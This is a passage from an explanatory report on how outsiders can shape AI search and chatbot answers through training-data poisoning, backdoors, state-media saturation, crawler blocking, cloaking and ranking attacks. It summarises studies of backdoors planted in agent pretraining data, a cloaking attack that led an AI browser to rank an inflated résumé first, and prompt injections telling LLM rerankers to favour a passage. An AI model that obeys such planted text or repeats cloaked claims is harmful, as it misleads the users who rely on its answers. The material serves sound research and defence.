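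Large models may still be vulnerable to planted text, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards and other studies found lasting effects. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the pretraining data of models that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoors survived later clean training and grew stronger with model size, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues saw with beliefs. But when the team used 2,500 documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the attack worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

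Small amounts of medical misinformation in training data have also affected models' answers. In a study by Alber and colleagues, described in the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a training set. Harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

Changing what a model learned is much easier for anyone who has a copy of its weights. For *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training existing models on false statements. When all the new text was false, the models visibly shifted toward the false answers after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. In one example, a model's answer changed from "puck" to "ball". Common, concrete facts like this shifted more than specialized ones. In several tests with retrieved pages, by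 contrast, models were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts than about obscure ones.

An outsider can't edit ChatGPT's weights, because OpenAI keeps them private. They could edit the weights of a model that anyone can download, then offer the altered copy to others.

### The odds for a retrieved page

The chance that a web page will change an answer similarly depends on a series of steps. The tool has to search, the search has to return the page, and the model has to endorse the page's claim, which means presenting it as its own advice or finding rather than just listing the page.

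P(answer changed) = P(search) × P(page returned, given a search) × P(claim endorsed, given the page)

The table applies this to a single false page. The chances that ChatGPT runs a search are cloro's figures for commercial and informational questions. The other numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Question | Search | Page returned | Claim endorsed | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
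| Which weedkiller should I buy? | 86.5% | 2% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Is this little-known new weedkiller any good? | 86.5% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| What is a raccoon? | 0.9% | 0.1% | 10% | About 1 in a million |

The middle term accounts for most of the difference between the two weedkiller questions. Thousands of pages answer the first question, but few mention the new product, so the false page has little competition on the second. A company that can choose which questions to target will do best with narrow ones.

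The 22% here and HALFLIFE's 0.13% measure different things. The first is the chance that an answer changes, and the second is the chance that one comment enters a training set. To change an answer through training, several more things have to happen:

P(answer changed) = P(enough copies included) × P(model learns the claim) × P(claim survives later training) × P(tool answers from its weights)

HALFLIFE helps only with the first term. Graf and colleagues' experiments with small models give some idea of the second and third, but they reached their 0.1% dose by mixing comments directly into the data, not by running a campaign on real websites. The last term is roughly the share of questions for which the tool doesn't search, which by cloro's figures is about 14% for commercial questions and 99% for informational ones. Even if an attacker spent months getting a weedkiller recommendation into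 the weights, ChatGPT might still search the web when asked about weedkillers.

### How quickly a change arrives and how far it spreads

Someone who puts a claim on a web page to influence search-based answers can ask the AI tool a relevant question, see whether it repeats the claim, and revise the page if it doesn't. Testing text planted in training data takes longer, because a developer must first collect the text and release a new model. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether the text had any effect.

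That wait can be long. For its investigation *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, tested a large Meta model whose training data ended in December 2023. Most pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, were newer than that, so the test couldn't show whether models had learned them.

Once a falsehood is in the weights, it can affect everyone who uses that model, including people who have turned search off. Text in a public archive may also reach several developers who train on it. A retrieved page can affect several products too, since some share an index, but only for questions that lead to that page.

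The page can also lose its influence quickly if a rival page outranks it or the site's owner deletes the comment that contains the claim. A learned falsehood lasts as long as people use the model. If the text is still in the archive when the developer trains the next model, that model could learn the falsehood too.

### Undoing the damage

DFRLab argues that training data is a more serious target than search results because the effects are permanent. When a propaganda site turns up in search results, an AI company can block it immediately. Once a model has learned the site's content, DFRLab says, the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch at great expense. DFRLab did not test whether retraining is the only fix, and the claim is probably too strong.

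Further training can sometimes weaken planted behavior without retraining the model from scratch. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues' instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from their models without targeting it.

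Hu and colleagues' backdoors, however, survived three stages of clean training, so a developer can't count on routine training to remove everything. The developer also has to know that something is wrong, which tests of general ability may not reveal. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on such tests, as did Alber and colleagues' model. An AI search tool that repeats a false page will often link to it, which gives users and the company somewhere to start, while a false claim from the weights has no link to its source.

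A company can also correct a falsehood that a model learned by giving it an accurate page. Models usually follow a supplied passage over what they learned, so a tool that retrieves an accurate page may give the right answer even if its model learned the wrong one. This works only when the tool searches and finds such a page.

Blocking a website also has limits. The people behind it can move the same text to a new address. If the claim is in a comment on a popular forum, blocking the forum would remove a lot of useful material too.

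### What the weights do for retrieval

Accurate knowledge learned in training can protect a model from false claims on web pages. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, GPT-5.5 rejected most false sentences, especially those about famous subjects, when told to use its own knowledge. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, flat denials of the correct answer also fooled stronger models less often. Neither result isolates the effect of learned knowledge, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in other ways and some subjects are easier than others.

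This protection is weak by default, since GPT-5.5 nearly always repeated the error when given only the false sentence and the question. An attacker who managed to change the weights could weaken the protection further, because a false page would then agree with what the model had learned.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence that outsiders can change what commercial models learn involves governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They argue that state control of the media affects a model's answers because the model learns from what the media publish.

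They began with China, where the ruling Communist Party's Publicity Department writes some news articles for newspapers to print. The researchers took 530,694 of these articles, and 198,872 from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for long stretches of matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set based on Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

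Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked those sites would still miss most of the documents.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so the team checked whether commercial models could complete distinctive 20-word phrases from state media when given the first ten words. The models came close to the original wording for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so the models had probably seen the state text during training.

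The researchers tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, Meta's open model, which had seen very little Chinese. They compared three kinds of Chinese text: articles scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media, and a random sample of CulturaX with the state material removed. Every version then received the same instruction tuning in English.

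After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

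Instruction tuning did not erase the effect here, though it nearly did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. This may be partly because Llama was trained on the state articles after all its other pretraining text, and models tend to retain recent material better. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train commercial models.

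The team then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language to hide which was originally in Chinese. They chose the originally Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

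Larger models showed a bigger gap between the languages. A language model judged the Chinese-language answers about China to be more favorable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern held for questions from real users.

The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English, or more critical.

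The models in the paper are now out of date, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers repeated the work with newer ones, and that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The researchers also say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may view its government differently for reasons unrelated to censorship. The Llama experiment shows that state text can cause such a shift, but not how much of the difference in commercial models it explains. The researchers say that no single study is conclusive and base their argument on all six together.

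Few others could copy this. The matching Chinese documents alone number in the millions, and they accumulated because a government could both supply articles to newspapers and suppress competing accounts, which a weedkiller company can't do. Even a government's influence was strongest in its own language, where it controls much of what people publish. After the extra training on scripted articles, Llama's answers shifted most in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

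The paper describes no web searches, so the answers presumably came from the models' weights. Web search might not correct the slant, because a question in Chinese could easily lead to Chinese pages, many of them written under the same controls.

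## How do crawlers decide what an AI tool can read?

Before a search system can rank a page, a program called a crawler has to fetch its text. The crawler may fail because the site's owner has asked crawlers to stay away, because the server blocks the request, or because the text appears only after a browser runs the page's code. If the crawler fails, the page can't influence the answer unless a copy exists somewhere else. The same obstacles affect training data, which crawlers also collect.

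### Asking crawlers to stay away

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers, or all of them, which parts of a site they may visit. Owners can also use it to request a minimum delay between visits and to give the location of a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. The file can't stop a program from opening a page it was told not to visit.

Crawlers differ in how well they follow robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tracked 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs for 40 days while varying the rules. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Crawlers from the best-known companies seem to comply more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies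 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written.

A site that doesn't want to rely on cooperation can have its server refuse the request. Chen, Chen and Karray measured this in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) by fetching pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They changed only the name their program gave in each request, using Chrome, ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and others. About 21% of the sites refused "ChatGPT-User" but accepted "Chrome". Only 0.5% refused "Firefox", and 5.7% refused an unfamiliar research bot.

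Sites probably refuse the real ChatGPT less often, because a server can check whether a request comes from an internet address that the AI company has published. The researchers' requests came from other addresses. When they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages whose sites had refused their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% of them. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. Many of the refusals therefore seem to be aimed at impostors, but they also affect small developers who have no published addresses.

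A site's robots.txt was a poor guide to whether its server would refuse a fetcher. Sites whose robots.txt did not bar the imitation fetchers accounted for 88% of the refusals they met, and 62% of the sites that barred a fetcher in robots.txt served it the page anyway. Many of these decisions happen at the companies that carry a site's traffic. Cloudflare and Akamai handled 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals.

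Paywalls also keep text away from AI tools, and some sites now charge crawlers as well as readers. In Chen and colleagues' data, 3.9% of refusals to AI programs were requests for payment.

A refusal can change the answer as well as remove a link. The researchers gave six open models the block pages from 38 refusals in place of the real pages. Differences in the answers that would matter to a user were 83 to 100 percentage points more frequent than between two ordinary visits to the same page.

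### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Some sites try hard to attract crawlers. For its April 2026 investigation, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt and sitemap, which make it easy for a crawler to find every article. It also suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the site as more valuable. The site was growing even faster than the archived part of it.

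DFRLab is too confident in predicting that these pages will "almost certainly skew" how future models answer questions about Russian foreign policy. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be about 0.002% of one release before developers filter it. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, instruction tuning removed most of the effect of a similar share of planted text. The share could be much higher on narrow subjects, though, and DFRLab expects more bias in languages with less training text. These figures don't show whether Pravda has changed answers through live search.

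To see whether a model had learned such pages, DFRLab used a completion test like Waight and colleagues'. It gave the opening sentence of an article to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model (one not yet trained to act as an assistant).

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most pages were too recent |
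| A January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | None of the text |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites, run by Chinese public relations firms | Pages with no article text | None of the text |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' contact details |

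The RT article repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, a subject with little other reporting. DFRLab thinks the model could recite the article because the archive had copied it so often. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as evidence that text in Common Crawl isn't always used to train a model, but a model can also train on a text without memorizing it.

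The model may also have learned the press release from a site that had nothing to do with Glassbridge. The release promoted a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, and companies usually send such releases to many websites at once.

DFRLab cautions that Meta removes duplicates and filters pages before training, so the archive differs from the model's training data. It also notes that the model, chosen because few base models of its size are public, was about two generations behind the best systems by April 2026. It adds that text completion cannot reveal exactly what was in the training data.

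### Pages that need a browser

The Glassbridge articles were missing because the sites' pages arrive almost empty, and a JavaScript program then adds the text in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl's crawler saves the original code without running the program, so it stored the pages without the articles. DFRLab notes that this design, which made the sites look modern, also kept them out of training data.

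Ordinary businesses have the same problem. In December 2024, the hosting company Vercel reported in *The rise of the AI crawler* that none of the crawlers it studied from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance and Perplexity ran JavaScript. Google's Gemini was an exception because it uses the same system as Google's search crawler, which runs JavaScript. Gaylard (2026), in *How AI Crawlers Read Websites and Why Your Content Might Be Hidden*, says the crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity still didn't run JavaScript in August 2026.

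Gaylard, who works for a digital agency, also tested a shop's product page. A crawler that didn't run JavaScript got 31% of the readable text, which didn't include the price, the specifications or the review score. That is only one page, but it shows how an AI tool asked which weedkiller to buy might find the manufacturer's description and miss the customers' low ratings. A tool that gets its results from Google's index might get both.

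Site owners can avoid this by building the complete page on their own server. Some do so only for crawlers. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2% to 0.6% of sites sent AI programs a finished page but sent browsers code to run.

### Old copies and other people's copies

Keeping a crawler out doesn't remove existing copies of a page. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies. The sites showed each visiting program different details, such as a person's hometown. If a chatbot later gave the hometown that only Google's crawler had seen, that detail must have come through Google.

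The researchers got usable answers from 18 chatbots. They counted 10 that repeated details shown only to the search crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, often with no public sign of a connection between the chatbot's company and the search company. ChatGPT repeated only details shown to OpenAI's own search crawler, so this test, from spring 2026, gave no sign of the Google results that Rudzki detected that summer.

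The team then took half the sites offline and gave the other half a robots.txt file that barred all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The researchers checked one and two weeks after the change, so they can't say how long the old copies last. They also didn't test barring crawlers from the start, which would probably have kept more of the sites' text out.

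An owner who wants to stay out of every chatbot may therefore have to leave search engines too, which is impractical for most businesses. Even that wouldn't remove copies on other people's websites. News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and Waight and colleagues found most of the matching Chinese state text on sites with no known link to the government. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found in 2025 that chatbots could sometimes identify articles from publishers that blocked their crawlers, and such copies may help explain why.

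### Showing crawlers a different page

A server can also admit a crawler but show it something other than what people see. *A Whole New World* (2025) defines this practice, called cloaking, as serving different content based on the visitor's identity. The server may recognize a crawler by the name it gives, its internet address, or its failure to run JavaScript. Search engines have dealt with cloaking for decades. People who click on a search result at least see the real page, but someone reading an AI summary may never open it.

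In SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), researchers invented a designer whose website looked normal to people but gave AI programs a damning profile. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the profile. In another test, Atlas scored five invented job candidates, one of whom had an inflated résumé that only AI programs could see. She came first with 88 points out of 100, but last with 26 when the same model read the résumé that people saw.

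SPLX sells security for AI systems, and its report gives only one ranking for each version. The designer was also an easy case, because no other page could contradict the false one. Still, the tests show that cloaking can work on commercial products.

Cloaking, or serving AI tools different content from what browsers receive, appears to be rare. About 4.6% of sites in Chen and colleagues' study gave "ChatGPT-User" different content from Chrome, but 2.9% did the same to an unknown research bot, so most of the difference wasn't specific to AI. After checking suspicious passages by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. On three of them, the text was harmless notes or documentation. The test would have missed any site that cloaks only for visitors from an AI company's real IP addresses.

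The fourth site was a major news publisher, which the study's references identify as *Time*. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, *Time* began making text-only copies of its pages for AI programs in June 2026 and soon added ads from Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. The ads use a question-and-answer format and are labeled as sponsored. Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces them, told Digiday that "when you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT".

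API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, found the ads on about a quarter of the *Time* pages it fetched. The Register also confirmed that *Time* treats AI crawlers differently, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. Nobody has shown yet that the ads change answers. The text is labeled as an ad, but users will know this only if the model includes it in its answer. A consultant quoted by Digiday warned that AI companies might treat such pages as cloaking and penalize them.

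These tests are easy to get wrong. API Evangelist first used curl, a common download program, to request a page from *Time* under the name GPTBot, and the server refused. When a different program used the same name, the server returned the page, ads included. The server had apparently been reacting to technical traces of curl rather than applying a policy against GPTBot.

### Who blocks AI crawlers

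Reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to use a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared thousands of sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that assesses news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing this was 23% in September 2023.

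Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern for GPTBot. It was unwelcome at 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The two findings aren't fully independent, because both studies used the same organization's ratings.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites nearly vanishes for ClaudeBot when servers do the blocking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under that name, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. When the requests used another Anthropic program's name, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites refused. Some of these sites may have refused only because the requests didn't really come from Anthropic, as in Chen and colleagues' test. Still, a misinformation site whose robots.txt allows crawlers may block them at the server.

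Some publishers choose which AI companies to admit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but barred others, which they attribute to licensing deals. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* describes a stricter approach, blocking every bot that isn't on an approved list. Reuters says this also saves it the cost of serving pages to the blocked bots.

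### Whether blocking leaves worse pages behind

If reliable sites block crawlers and unreliable ones don't, the text crawlers can still collect should become less reliable. The evidence for this is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a filtered English training set made from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Blocking may not be the only cause, since OpenAI didn't announce its crawler, GPTBot, until 2023.

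Either way, this is a tiny part of the data. The researchers also scored random samples of FineWeb for educational quality, using the model its makers use to select educational text. The share that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The effect may be delayed, though, because over 20% of the educational text collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages.

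*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained with and without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those pages out made little difference overall but caused a noticeable loss in medicine.

Blocking crawlers may also make obscure facts harder for AI tools to find. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of factual questions for testing models, excluded every question whose reference pages were on sites that used robots.txt controls for AI. This removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4%. Many of the answers could also be on other sites, but the original questions were often so specialized that only a few sites would have them.

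So blocking has done little measurable harm to training data as a whole, but it can remove much of the good material on a narrow subject. For example, if the few medical sites that discuss a new weedkiller's health effects all block AI crawlers, the manufacturer's page may be the main source left. These studies all concern training. Sites block search crawlers less often than training crawlers, so the effect on answers that use live search could be smaller.

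### Perplexity's disputed crawler

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around blocks. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the tests in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and barred all crawlers from them, but Perplexity still answered detailed questions about their contents. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it saw requests from a visitor posing as Chrome and using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this visitor made 3 million to 6 million requests a day across its network. ChatGPT stopped crawling when it met the same barriers.

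Perplexity denied it. According to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*, the company said Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or confused Perplexity with BrowserBase, an outside service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. According to Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, the company also argued that opening a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling, so the rules for crawlers shouldn't apply.

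If Cloudflare mistook BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's, that could explain the traffic figures, but not how Perplexity was able to answer questions about the test sites. Perplexity's argument that it was fetching pages for users could explain those answers, because Cloudflare's staff had asked about the sites by name. AI companies still disagree about whether robots.txt covers such visits. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells tools for blocking bots.

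Later evidence doesn't settle whether Perplexity disguises its crawlers. In Seiden and colleagues' test in spring 2026, Perplexity repeated only details shown to its declared crawler and to Google's. Two weeks after the sites added robots.txt, the researchers could no longer detect any of those details in its answers. But the sites never blocked Perplexity at the server, and Cloudflare says that kind of block triggered the disguised visits.

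Crawlers still have a reason to hide their identity. In Chen and colleagues' main test, 61% of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome. Engineers are working on a standard that would let a program prove its identity with a digital signature, and Cloudflare says OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

### Google's opt-out

Publishers complained that they had no practical way to keep Google from using their text in AI Overviews. Blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt keeps a site's text out of Gemini's training, but not out of AI Overviews. Until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by leaving Google's search results or giving up its snippet there. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two randomized experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared.

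The education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media sued Google in 2025. A US court dismissed both cases in 2026, and the companies have appealed. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without a penalty in search. Google made an opt-out setting available to all sites worldwide on August 31, and says using it doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking.

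Almost nobody seems to have used the setting. Only a site's owner can see it, so Liu looked for sites that kept their search ranking but lost their citations in AI Overviews. The marketing firm Zyppy, the one site known to have tried the setting, showed this pattern. Liu then checked 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, expecting them to be the most eager to leave. A week after the change, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of them. Search results collected through mid-November showed no sign that many sites left later.

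Liu concludes that Google's old terms weren't what kept most sites in AI Overviews. Publishers may still be unhappy there but stay, because a site that leaves gives up any clicks from its citations while its competitors can stay and take its place. Blocking AI crawlers is also only a rough sign that a site wants to leave, because nearly two-thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended used a ready-made list from Cloudflare.

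## Which pages are selected, and who can write to them?

After a crawler has copied a page, a search system still has to select it from everything else in the index. Search systems often do this in two passes. A fast method picks a large set of candidates, then a slower one ranks them. The model that writes the answer reads only the top few.

Someone who wants to change an AI tool's answer can try to move their own page up the ranking or add text to a page that already ranks well. Adding text is often easier, because many AI tools take a sizable share of their sources from sites like Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post.

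### How a search system ranks pages

The oldest approach is to match words. A page scores higher if it repeats the words in the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. In a simple version, the score of page *d* for query *q* is:

score(q, d) = Σ tf(w, d) × log(N / n(w))

The sum covers each word *w* in the query, where tf(w, d) is the number of times the word appears on page *d*, *N* is the number of pages in the index, and n(w) is the number of them that contain the word. In "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", "lawn" and "weeds" count for much more than "how" because "how" is on nearly every page. BM25, a widely used formula of this kind, adds less to the score for each extra repetition of a word and adjusts for the length of the page.

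Newer systems, like Microsoft's Web IQ, match meanings by comparing vectors. They can calculate the passages' vectors in advance, so when a question arrives, they only have to process the query.

A reranker then examines the candidates more closely and reorders them, which is practical for a short list but would be far too slow for a whole index. Some rerankers are language models. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to use one. The model can rate pages one at a time (pointwise ranking), pick the better of two (pairwise), or read the whole list and return it in a new order (listwise).

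### Tricking the ranker

When search engines mainly counted words, a weedkiller company could move up the results by repeating "weedkiller" throughout its page. Simple filters could often catch the repetition. If a ranker compares meanings instead, a single natural-sounding sentence can move a page up, and that is harder to filter out.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained language models to write such sentences. For each test query, BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages from a standard collection of 8.8 million, and MiniLM, a small reranker, ranked them. The researchers then added one sentence that had to fit the topic without answering the query to some of the low-ranked passages. The table shows how many of the altered passages reached the top ten.

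| Ranker | Passages that MiniLM had ranked 51–100 | Passages that MiniLM had ranked 996–1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, which compares vectors | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr, a language model | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The sentences worked best on MiniLM, whose rankings the researchers had used to train the writing models. The researchers also knew the query in advance, tried several sentences, and kept the one that raised the passage's rank the most. A site owner trying this on Google would have to wait for the crawler to return after each change.

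An attacker may instead want to hide a page, such as a forum thread that criticizes the company's weedkiller. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added ten tokens to relevant documents without knowing the queries, the retriever or the rest of the collection. They used a different model to find tokens that would push a document's vector away from questions on its topic.

Six of the seven retrievers tested then returned fewer of the relevant documents in their top 50. The largest average drop was from 44.2% to 37.5%. Results for the seventh, Qwen3-Embedding, barely changed. A reranker can't restore the missing documents, because it only receives pages that the first pass has kept.

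The method was much worse at promoting a page. When Li and colleagues reversed it to push an unrelated document into the results, that document appeared in the top 50 only 0.6% of the time, up from 0.2%.

Language-model rerankers may also obey instructions contained in the pages they compare, a problem known as prompt injection. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added instructions for the ranker to treat a passage as the most relevant one. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that such an attack counts as a success only if the added text changes the ranker's decision in that passage's favor.

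When the models ranked a whole list, the altered passage came first more than 99% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini, but about 29% of the time with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. Qian and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the way models follow instructions, so a model that follows them better may also be easier to manipulate.

Success rates like these depend heavily on the design of the test. Earlier tests of two methods for promoting a product always placed that product last in the list. Xing and colleagues shuffled the list, so that an unaltered product would have an average rank of about 5.5. One of the earlier methods then gave average ranks between 5.6 and 6.9, slightly worse than the unaltered average. Their own method gave averages between 2.4 and 5.3, but it uses the model's internal calculations to choose words, and they tested it on only four small open models.

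All these experiments used a fixed collection or list. On the live web, an attacker would also have to get the page into the index, and commercial search engines consider more than a page's text. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) points out that such work does not show which of the sites cited by AI tools an ordinary publisher can post to.

### How AI sources differ from ordinary search results

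Grossman and colleagues' December 2025 comparison of Google's products shows which sites gain when an AI product picks the sources. The researchers looked up each site in Tranco, a popularity ranking made for academic use, and ran 100 of their queries twice to see how much the sources changed.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of sources | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.68 |
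| Top source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Share of all sources from those 1,000 sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Overlap between two runs of a query (1 = identical) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The difference in the top source matters because AI Overviews show only three sources until the user clicks to see the rest. Popularity is only a rough guide to quality, since a less popular site could be a specialist's blog or a page written to attract AI tools. Both AI products cited government and educational sites less often than ordinary search did, but they were not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats.

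For questions about US politicians, the team also checked credibility ratings, which were available for about half the sources. Of the rated sources, 10.6% in ordinary search had a medium or low rating, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini.

Some of the differences come from the sites' own choices. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, or several large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and Yelp. All of them block Google-Extended in robots.txt, and Gemini respects that block. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The researchers controlled for a site's popularity and subject, but sites that block Google-Extended may differ in other ways.

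Bing's results also overlap little with Google's ordinary results. The researchers compared lists using rank-biased overlap, which scores agreement from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top results. It averaged 0.23 between AI Overviews and Google Search, and 0.14 between Google Search and Bing in a smaller sample. A tool's choice of search engine may therefore matter as much as whether an AI product picks the sources.

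AI Overviews were also sensitive to wording. The rank-biased overlap between their source lists was 0.69 for two identical searches, but fell to 0.49 after a small edit such as changing "what is" to "what's". This makes it hard for anyone to be sure that a given page will appear.

AI Overviews cited YouTube more often than ordinary search did. A single public post can sometimes determine an answer. When the team searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it took place, the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the only one that said Paul had won was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

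### The same public pages keep coming back

In a study first released in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech examined how often deep-research agents rely on user-generated content, meaning pages to which the public can add text. They found that different searches often led to the same few pages, so outsiders who can't predict an agent's searches may still be able to manipulate it.

The study used 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service, where to find Mexican food near Austin and which cryptocurrency to buy. Each group contained one to three starting questions and ten rephrasings of each. The researchers drew the questions from topics where people often rely on public forums and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

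Three of the agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) are open systems, so the researchers could see every page these agents retrieved. For OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, they could see only the citations. The table shows the share of these pages and citations that came from eight public platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

| Agent | Share of retrieved addresses | Share of citations |
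| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 12.1% |
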